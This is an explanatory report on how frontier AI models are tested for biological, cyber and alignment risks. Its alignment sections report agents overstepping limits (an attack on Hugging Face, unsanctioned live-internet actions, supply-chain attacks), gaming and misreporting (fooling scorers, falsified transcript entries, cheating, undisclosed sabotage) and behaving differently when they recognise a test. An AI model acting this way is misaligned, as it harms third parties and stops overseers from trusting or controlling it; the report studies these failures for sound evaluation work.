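Evaluators start from a harm they want to prevent, such as a small group making a known biological weapon or an attacker taking over a company's network. They ask experts where people who attempt it usually fail. Basic facts about pathogens are in textbooks, so a model that knows them adds little risk. Evaluators learn more by testing models on the steps where people get stuck, such as working out why an experiment failed. In biology, they usually ask about general methods or use a harmless organism in place of a dangerous one.

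Evaluators next have to get the model to perform at its best, which researchers call elicitation. Developers often give them a version with refusals and filters switched off, since a thief or a skilled user might remove these later. Evaluators also have to give the model tools, time and computing power. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, limits a model to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) on each of its shorter cyber tasks, so that it can compare models released years apart. AISI acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this limit understates what the models can do.

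A model's score can depend on how the evaluator treats refusals. If a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 60 of the other 80 correctly, it scores 60 per cent when refusals count as wrong answers and 75 per cent when the evaluator leaves them out. Two governments could therefore run the same test on the same model and disagree about whether it had exceeded a 70 per cent threshold.

Evaluators also need a human comparison to interpret scores. They can compare the model with experts, which is fairly cheap, or compare people who have the model with similar people who have only the internet. The second comparison measures uplift.

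Raj Panjabi, formerly the top biosecurity official at the White House, argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026) that a threshold is useful only if people have agreed beforehand what will happen when it is crossed. When bird flu infected a Cambodian man and killed his daughter in 2023, the national security adviser asked whether to brief the president at once. Panjabi recalls telling him to wait, because officials had already chosen sustained spread between people as their trigger. For AI, he proposes watching for evidence that someone without advanced training has used a model to solve experimental problems that used to need expert judgement. That would be a much better trigger than a chatbot answering an alarming question, but much harder to observe.

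### Question sets

The best-known biological question set is the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory problems in virology and leaves out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick out every correct one. Random guessing would succeed about one time in 16 with four statements, and less often with more. Experts, who may use any resource except AI and their colleagues, get about 22 per cent of the questions right.

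The claim that AI models beat expert virologists comes from this test. Götting and colleagues, who introduced it in 2025, found that OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. According to the review of earlier work in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), o3 did better than 94 per cent of the virologists, even in their own specialities. Newer models score higher. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risk, reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that OpenAI's latest flagship scored about 61 per cent on both the original test and a revised version that is harder to answer by exploiting clues in the wording. The model did slightly better than its predecessors on a test about human pathogens but worse on two other biology tests, and SecureBio saw no distinct jump in ability.

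Question sets take little time and money to run. SecureBio received the model on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings four days later. But scores are easy to compare wrongly. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers only 107 of the virology test's 279 questions, because the other 172 need images. A score on those 107 text-only questions is weak evidence of how a model would do on the full test.

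Models may also have seen the answers, or something close to them, in training. OpenAI has tried to avoid this with Bio-Probe, a test in which a model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments that academics have run but not published, according to the company's description in Turner (2026), *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*. But 21 results is a small sample, and each is usable only until the academics publish it.

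The more basic limitation is that a question set does not measure what a person does with the answers. A virologist who scores 22 per cent can still run a laboratory, consult colleagues and try again the next day.

### Planning tasks and computer work

Longer tasks are closer to real use. Zhang and colleagues gave novices difficult biology problems that can be solved entirely on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants who could use several leading AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also outperformed experts working without it on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

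The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, which suggests uplift could grow as people become better at using AI, even if the models stay the same. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. The study was fairly small, though. Ten people without scientific training did most of the written work, and 47 with programming experience did the coding tasks. Participants knew whether they had AI, which may have affected how hard they tried.

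Anthropic runs an exercise in which teams of experts use its model to work on a difficult scientific problem and graders judge their reports. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the company released in November 2026. Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model exaggerated how new its ideas were. The results show that the model saves experts a lot of time on reading and computation, but there is little sign so far that the plans would work.

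### The laboratory trial of 2025

A controlled trial in a real laboratory gives the strongest evidence, and the largest one so far found much less uplift than the computer studies did. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, running without safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

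The participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks that together simulated producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and the supply list included materials they did not need. The staff who judged the results did not know which group had produced them.

The researchers had registered their main measure, the number of people who completed the three central tasks, in advance. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be chance, and the result is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

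Other measures favoured AI slightly. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others, a difference that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked across the tasks, 21 were reached by a larger share of the AI group. AI helped less with a task that involved choosing pieces of DNA, because the models often recommended the wrong ones.

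After seeing these results, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a single statistical model. It estimated that AI would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI helped at all was 85.5 per cent. This is probably the best single estimate of how mid-2025 AI models affected novices' laboratory work, but it deserves less weight than a measure chosen in advance, and its interval includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit.

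The trial was too small to reliably detect a benefit from AI at the success rates it recorded. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that AI gave no help.

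The models available to the participants included o3, which had outscored nearly all the virologists on the question set. A novice may not know what to ask, or may fail to notice when an answer is wrong. Manual skills are also hard to learn from text, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Two in five of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Those who used AI more did no better at growing cells, and the group came to see it as less useful over the eight weeks.

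The trial cannot show how much 2026 models would help the same people. Models have since gained about 17 points on the virology test, and OpenAI now tests whether an agent can carry out a simulated laboratory workflow alone. The trial also cannot show whether a novice could complete a whole project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. In other ways it may understate the danger, because participants could not study the tasks at home, worked without partners and had to stop after eight weeks, while a determined group would face none of these limits.

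By early December 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and reported it in February 2026, by which time developers had released several new models. A participant in a Federation of American Scientists roundtable said that research that shaped policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and tested models built in 2022. If governments waited for laboratory trials under an international agreement, they would always be judging old models. They could instead run trials every year or so to learn which of the cheaper tests predict real uplift, then rely on those tests between trials.

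### Testing biological design tools

Trials with novices suit chatbots better than biological design tools, whose users are usually trained scientists. To measure uplift from a design tool, evaluators would have to compare scientists who use it with equally skilled scientists who use the best older methods.

Evaluators also need a way to tell whether a design works. Computer predictions are easy to make but can be wrong, and most of the genomes that the phage researchers built failed. Building a design shows whether it works, but nobody should build a dangerous virus to learn whether a tool can design one. Evaluators therefore have to test harmless designs and infer how the tool would perform on harmful ones. That inference is weakest for a tool like Evo 2, because further training could add an ability that its developers left out.

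SecureBio tests whether an AI agent can rebuild a published biological tool from the scientific papers that describe it. A version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards reached between 78 and 107 per cent of the published performance, depending on the task. If agents can do this reliably, withholding a risky tool's weights while publishing its method may do little to limit access to it. Testers would then have to consider which tools a general model can recreate, as well as which ones anyone can download.

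SecureBio also measures whether an agent can get sequences past the software that screens DNA orders. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8 per cent without safeguards, slightly below its predecessor's 72.8. An early version that lacked only the automatic filters refused 2.1 per cent of these requests, although earlier models tested that way had refused them all. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout. A model can have both a high ability score and a high refusal rate, so evaluators have to report both.

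### A simulated attack on a company network

Cyber evaluators can test a whole attack. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks with weaknesses for a model to find. In one range, "The Last Ones", an AI agent starts with access to a fictional company's network but no passwords. To reach a protected database, it has to complete 32 steps across about 20 computers in four parts of the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

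In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the 32-step range. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. By May AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Both versions had the same name, so a regulator could not have told from a certificate naming only "Mythos Preview" which abilities it covered.

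The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished "The Last Ones" in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI later put the figure at 3 of 10. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 finished once in 10 attempts, according to TechInformed. Moonshot later published the model's weights.

"The Last Ones" has no defenders, and the agent is not penalised for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems after someone had given it access. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) describes how AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two models solved it the first time AISI used it.

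GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded (Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models worked without human help and found routes that its staff had not intended. But a configuration error gave them more access at the start than AISI had planned. The cyber range also had no human security team, and one of Windows' main protections was off for technical reasons, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI still regards the results as a minimum, since better tools or a human partner might improve them.

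### Why cyber ability is easier to measure

A simulated network runs the same kinds of software as a real one, so an attack that works in the test is much closer to a real attack than a correct answer about virology is to a working virus. The result is also clear, because the model either gets control of the target or doesn't. A failed attack harms nobody, so evaluators can repeat the test as often as they can afford.

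A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy took about 15 hours and cost $168, so its 12 runs cost roughly $2,000, not counting the work of building the range. By comparison, the trial by Hong and colleagues took more than 22,000 hours of human work, with 153 people each attending about 37 four-hour sessions.

Outsiders can sometimes confirm cyber results too. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser, which its maker, Mozilla, classified as highly severe, according to Business Today's *An AI model that can hack?*. Biological evaluators have no similar outside check, because confirming that a model had helped design a more dangerous pathogen would mean making the pathogen.

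AISI's cyber ranges measure what a model can do alone. AISI did not measure how much the Astra models would help a human attacker, although many real attacks would probably combine a human and a model. The biological trials focus more on how much a model helps a person, because a person still has to do most of the laboratory work.

Tests are also hard to keep up to date. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It revised this to 4.7 months in February 2026, and the next two leading models exceeded that trend too. They succeeded so often on the longest tasks in the set, which would take a human expert up to 12 hours, that AISI could no longer measure their limits with any precision. This supports James Lewis's objection that fixed performance thresholds would not last. If a treaty named a specific test, every leading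 model could pass it within a year.

### What ten runs can show

AISI gave most models ten attempts at the cyber range "The Last Ones" because each attempt uses a lot of computing. Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish the range, but far too few to establish how often it would.

Suppose a model finishes 3 runs out of 10. Its true success rate, meaning the rate over a very large number of runs, could be 30 per cent, but a somewhat worse model could have been lucky and a better one unlucky. The standard calculation finds the lowest true rate that would still give 3 or more successes in 2.5 per cent of such tests, which is about 7 per cent. It then finds the highest true rate that would still give 3 or fewer successes in 2.5 per cent of them, about 65 per cent. Together they form a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 65 per cent. The same method gives these intervals for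 AISI's results:

| Model | Runs completed | True rates compatible with the result |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5, as AISI reported in May | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |

All four intervals overlap, so these runs alone cannot prove that the later version of Mythos Preview is better than the first, though it probably is. Even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true rate as low as 74 per cent.

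A rule might require a developer to add safeguards if its model succeeds in at least five of ten runs. A model with a true success rate of 40 per cent would trigger this rule by chance 37 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 60 per cent would escape it 17 per cent of the time. With 100 runs and the same 50 per cent threshold, both errors would fall below 3 per cent. The developer of a borderline model would also have a reason to ask for retests, and if the rule let it count the most favourable result, it would eventually pass.

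Evaluators can learn more from expensive runs by counting the steps completed, as AISI does, so that a run that fails at step 30 scores better than one that fails at step 5. They can also use many small tasks. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic tested its models on 1,829 software flaws that others had already published. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 per cent of them and Opus 5.5 found 81.3 per cent. With that many tasks, chance would move each score by only a point or two, so the gap is real. But finding a known flaw is much easier than taking over a network, and some of the flaws may have appeared in the training data. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 also tested whether the model could turn known flaws into working attacks, and NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's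 Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the results with 95 per cent intervals.

Ten runs can sensibly support only a coarse rule in a treaty. For example, the treaty could require closer testing after a single success on a hard range, but any duty that depended on a particular success rate would need many more attempts. The same caution applies to the laboratory trial, where a success rate of 5 per cent meant only four people.

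### The companies' own levels

No government has set thresholds of this kind for the whole industry, so developers use their own. Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1.

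OpenAI uses the levels High and Critical for several kinds of risk. In the 2025 version of its rules, a model is High in biology if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It is Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole process without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets, with little or no human guidance.

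| Level | Models at that level |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, CB-2 | None of these |
| OpenAI, High in biology | GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |
| OpenAI, Critical in biology | Neither of these |
| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol |

The Indian Express' *OpenAI's new Astra model can code better* reports that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first general OpenAI model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, which GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached. This agrees with AISI's later finding that Astra could solve Zero Energy and Sol could not.

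CB-1 and OpenAI's High level in biology are similar, since both concern people with basic training and known weapons. The upper levels match less well, because a model that could run an automated laboratory but had no original ideas might reach OpenAI's Critical level without reaching CB-2. OpenAI also uses the same labels for very different harms, so a Critical rating in cybersecurity does not mean that a model poses any biological danger. Anthropic's summaries of its September models give cyber results but no comparable cyber level, so a reader cannot tell whether Opus 5.5 would be Critical by OpenAI's definition.

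The companies also have a lot of discretion in applying their levels. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists separate tests for the High and Critical levels in biology, and experts then judge the results together. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the company kept the model below CB-2 because it shared several weaknesses that had ruled out Mythos 5.1. The company admitted some uncertainty about Mythos 5.1. Thezvi agreed that Mythos 5.2 belonged below CB-2 but complained that Anthropic had not said what score would have changed its mind. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi thought OpenAI's new models were probably not Critical in biology but was not confident.

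Relying on judgement is defensible when the tests are this uncertain, and a company that followed a single score might be wrong more often. But outsiders cannot predict or check the decision, which is a drawback for an international agreement. A company can also change the definition. *Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic did so in August 2026, when it updated its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. A shared threshold would need one definition and one set of tests for all developers. Cybersecurity is closest to having such tests, and AISI expects to try models from other companies on Zero Energy.

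## Testing whether models behave as intended

An alignment test, unlike a capability test, measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. Amodei wants common tests for three risks, and alignment is the hardest of them to test in a way that rival governments could accept.

A model that behaves well in every test may still misbehave in other situations, because its behaviour varies with the task, the instructions, the available tools and how hard it is to succeed honestly. Proving that a model has an ability is easier, since one success is enough.

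Alignment tests also have no agreed unit. Evaluators can count completed laboratory tasks in biological tests and completed steps of a network attack in cyber tests. For alignment, one evaluator might report the share of runs with any violation, while another might report only serious violations per thousand tasks. Evaluators would also have to decide whether a false progress report is worse than using a password without permission.

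The same act can be a success in one test and a failure in another. In Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, the task was to break into the research systems. A model that broke into another company's systems on the way would have shown the same skill, but it would have done something nobody asked for. A model that obeyed its government's order to attack a foreign network would be aligned in the narrow sense of doing what its user intended.

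### Staged scenarios and automated audits

In a staged scenario, evaluators give a model an ordinary job, such as repairing software, and add an opportunity or a reason to misbehave. They might leave a password in a file or set a goal that the model cannot reach honestly. They run the scenario many times and count how often the model breaks the rules. They can also change one detail and see whether the behaviour changes. But they only find the kinds of failure that they thought to stage.

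In an automated audit, one AI model plays the part of users and tools in hundreds of conversations, improvising to draw out bad behaviour, and another model reads and scores the transcripts. Anthropic published a tool for this, Petri, in October 2025 and tried it on 14 leading models. Automated audits cost little to run and cover a wider range of situations, including ones that no human tester would have written. Their scores depend on the judging model, though, so evaluators using different judges could score the same model differently.

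### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious alignment failure that any company disclosed in 2026 happened during a capability test. In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw did not offer a way in.

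Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what happened next. They worked for METR, a US non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but on 8 July one agent set up a message board. About 1,200 eventually used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face that began on 11 July.

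Within hours of finding one another, the agents had a way to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. In their written reasoning, they assumed that the scoring software would read their transcripts and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were trying to evade.

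The agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but they joined anyway, partly to help the other agents. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack started, more than 90 per cent soon took part. Some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the group. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts (7 per cent) also contained entries the agents had falsified. The falsified entries that investigators found were all small trials, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

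The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI set the period they could examine and could remove confidential details from their report. They could not run the model that was mainly responsible.

That model was an internal OpenAI research system running with reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) argued that the guardrails on its public products would have identified the attack as unsafe. The behaviour therefore depended on missing guardrails, broken tasks, an unusually persistent model and infrastructure that the agents shared. The incident is weak evidence about how a customer's chatbot behaves. It matters more for companies' internal work, where many agents now run for days on hard problems, and which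 most tests made just before release would not cover.

### Unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests

Later in July, a government evaluator, AISI, also had an incident while comparing two simulated networks in 122 runs with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

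Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one run. Such actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about 21 per cent, and in 1 of Sol's 35, or about 3 per cent. These percentages are a poor basis for comparing the models. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. OpenAI reports that Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view. The runs therefore influenced one another, which violates the independence assumed by the usual statistics.

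AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, and nobody had told the agents how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution, but in others the agent misbehaved even when it had what it needed to solve the task properly. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the outcome unsurprising under such conditions. That is a fair comment on AISI's precautions, but it does not explain why an agent would invent people to deceive a stranger.

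In September, AISI published a safer test of the same kind of behaviour, using a simulation with no live systems and again with the cyber filters off. It counted how often models completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting harmful code in software that others will install. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra still occasionally completed an attack when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

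Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked for permission. If the automated reply had been a plain "no", Astra's rate might have been much lower.

OpenAI's testing ranked the two newer models in the opposite order. According to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48 per cent of cases and Astra in none. OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol. Both sets of results may be correct, because one model can respect clearly marked boundaries more often than another and still go further when boundaries are vague. But if a treaty set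 a maximum rate of unsanctioned actions, Astra might pass one of these tests and fail the other.

### Reading records, reasoning and internal activity

Evaluators can also look for misbehaviour that has already happened. After Claude models reached real systems during cyber evaluations, Anthropic searched its stored transcripts. One scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic reports that the search found the four incidents it already knew about and no others as serious. A search this large is good evidence that a known kind of failure is rare, but weaker evidence about unfamiliar failures. The reviewer also came from the same family of models as the agents under review.

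Training records, unlike staged scenarios, can show how a bad tendency arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to ask, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's fix would remove the cause. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. Investigators would need deep access to the company, and Amodei wants his embedded evaluators to assess training as well as finished models.

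Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and evaluators can read it. This helped in July, when the agents openly discussed fooling the scorer. Forkast reports that AISI found monitors much less reliable when they read only Sol's actions than when they also read its reasoning. In one type of test, evaluators start a model partway through a task where sabotage is already under way. In 76 per cent of the cases where Sol actively continued the sabotage, it reasoned about the sabotage but did not disclose it. An evaluator who saw only Sol's final reports would have missed most of these cases.

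A model's written reasoning is not a complete record of how it reaches a decision. When AISI studied cheating on its cyber tests, it found that the models often wrote nothing about the cheating in their reasoning and did not reliably admit it. OpenAI acknowledges that Astra could write reasoning that evades monitors under adversarial conditions. It also claims that Astra cannot hide messages in ordinary-looking text, but *GPT-6 Astra*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, calls this claim unjustified. If a developer punished models for writing about misbehaviour, the models might simply stop writing about it, so a treaty that failed models for suspicious reasoning could destroy the evidence it relied on.

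Researchers can also examine the numerical activity inside a model that produces its words. They look for patterns that correspond to an idea, such as deception or being in a test, and then strengthen or suppress them. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising a test, and the model misbehaved more often in some scenarios. This method does not depend on what a model writes about itself, but researchers can still interpret only a small part of the activity. It also requires access to the model's weights, which companies guard closely.

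### Models that recognise a test

The Sonnet 4.5 experiment points to the most serious threat to the validity of alignment tests, which is that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Its score would then overstate how well it will behave in use.

In 2025 Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests for deception, worked with OpenAI to train two models against covert rule-breaking. Covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent of test cases for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. But after the training, the models more often mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers made the models more aware of being tested, and more common when they made them less aware. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognising the tests.

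Models' awareness of being tested has since become a bigger problem. In early 2026 Apollo gave no formal verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 because the model commented on being tested so often that the results would have meant little. In April AISI reported that an agent inside one of its isolated test environments had identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research. AISI also said that awareness of the simulation was the main limitation of its September results for Astra.

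More realistic tests can be harder for models to recognise as tests. When evaluators modelled coding tasks closely on real use, four models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did little better than chance at telling the tests from real work. To keep this up, evaluators would have to rebuild the tests for each generation of models and keep them secret, which is awkward when many governments are supposed to share and inspect them.

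Models can also mistake real systems for a test. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to real systems. AISI could not establish when its own agents had treated their targets as real. Evaluators therefore have to consider whether a model that attacks or behaves well in a simulation would do the same outside it.

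A developer could deliberately exploit a model's ability to recognize tests. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them, and the company sold cars with it for years before regulators exposed the scheme. A government that wanted its models to pass a shared alignment test could train them on similar scenarios, and might not consider this cheating.

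### How evaluators count cheating

Cheating makes every kind of test score harder to interpret. AISI defines it as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to achieve a task's goal. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's July 2026 analysis sometimes tried to cheat, and that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6 per cent of tests. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* adds that these rates are lower bounds, because the AI monitor that looked for cheating may have missed some.

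METR had the same problem when it tried to measure Sol's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Sol exploited faults in the test software and used forbidden strategies, such as extracting information about hidden tests. METR calculated three time horizons, each treating the cheating differently, and concluded that none was robust.

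As with refusals, the scoring rule can determine whether a model crosses a threshold. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 50 honestly, cheats on 20 and fails 30.

| Treatment of the 20 cheated tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 50 ÷ 100 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 50 ÷ 80 | 62.5% |
| Count them as successes | 70 ÷ 100 | 70% |

If a treaty required safeguards for models that scored above 60 per cent on a capability test, and cheated tasks counted as failures, a model that cheated more would look less capable and might not be covered. An alignment evaluator would report from the same runs that the model cheated 20 per cent of the time.

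### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose that a model completes 300 test runs without a single failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no failures would be

> 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or about 5 per cent.

If a model completes 300 test runs without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent level of confidence. The upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs, which statisticians call the rule of three. A 1 per cent rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses, and a popular model may handle far more than a million tasks a day.

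Evaluators would need about 300,000 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate above one in 100,000. Those runs would cost about $50 million at $168 each, the typical cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts on Zero Energy. Shorter tests are much cheaper. Socket reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks recorded 34 flags at the third severity level or higher for GPT-6 Astra, or about one per 1,600 tasks. The seriousness of each flag would matter more than the total.

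The calculation also assumes that failures happen independently, like coin tosses. But once a few agents had found a way into Hugging Face, hundreds of others joined the attack within hours. A model with a very low average failure rate could still cause a disaster if many copies of it failed together. Ordinary tests run copies separately, so they would not reveal this risk.

### Safety cases and sound processes

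Because scores are so unreliable, some specialists would instead ask a developer for a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular training or deployment context. British regulators already require safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. An AI developer might argue that its model is unable to do serious harm, or that monitoring and isolation would prevent the harm if the model attempted it. The developer would have to give evidence for each step of the argument. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* publicly argues in this way that the safeguards around a model at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity were strong enough for release.

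A safety case can combine evidence that a single score could not capture, such as staged scenarios, searches of old transcripts and attempts to get past a monitor. The developer also has to state its assumptions. A safety case for the July evaluation would have had to explain why agents running with reduced safeguards could not reach the internet, and someone might have checked that explanation. Because the argument can rest on the controls around the model, a model cannot pass simply by behaving well in a test it recognises.

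But the developer writes the safety case and wants to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it already assumed that the aircraft was safe. The RAF could examine its own aircraft, but a foreign government would have to judge a rival's safety case without seeing much of the evidence, and two governments could read the same document and disagree. Safety cases also go out of date quickly, since an argument that a model lacks an ability fails as soon as further training adds it.

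Governments could instead require sound processes. Developers would have to isolate agents during risky tests, monitor them while they run and investigate warning signs before continuing. An inspector can check whether monitoring was switched on much more easily than whether a model is trustworthy. AISI drew similar lessons from its own incident, which it detected through general security monitoring. It now plans to watch evaluations as they run and to justify internet access each time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) combines the approaches, with legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing.

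A company could follow every required process and still train a model that misbehaves in a new way, and AISI describes detecting such failures as an urgent, unsolved problem. Fixed procedures would also suit large companies better than a university team. The July attack, however, was not a wholly new kind of failure. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and the company missed or did not act on several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A duty to stop and investigate could have prevented the attack without an agreed alignment score, but only if someone at OpenAI had recognised the signs.

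## Deciding who runs the tests and what they may see

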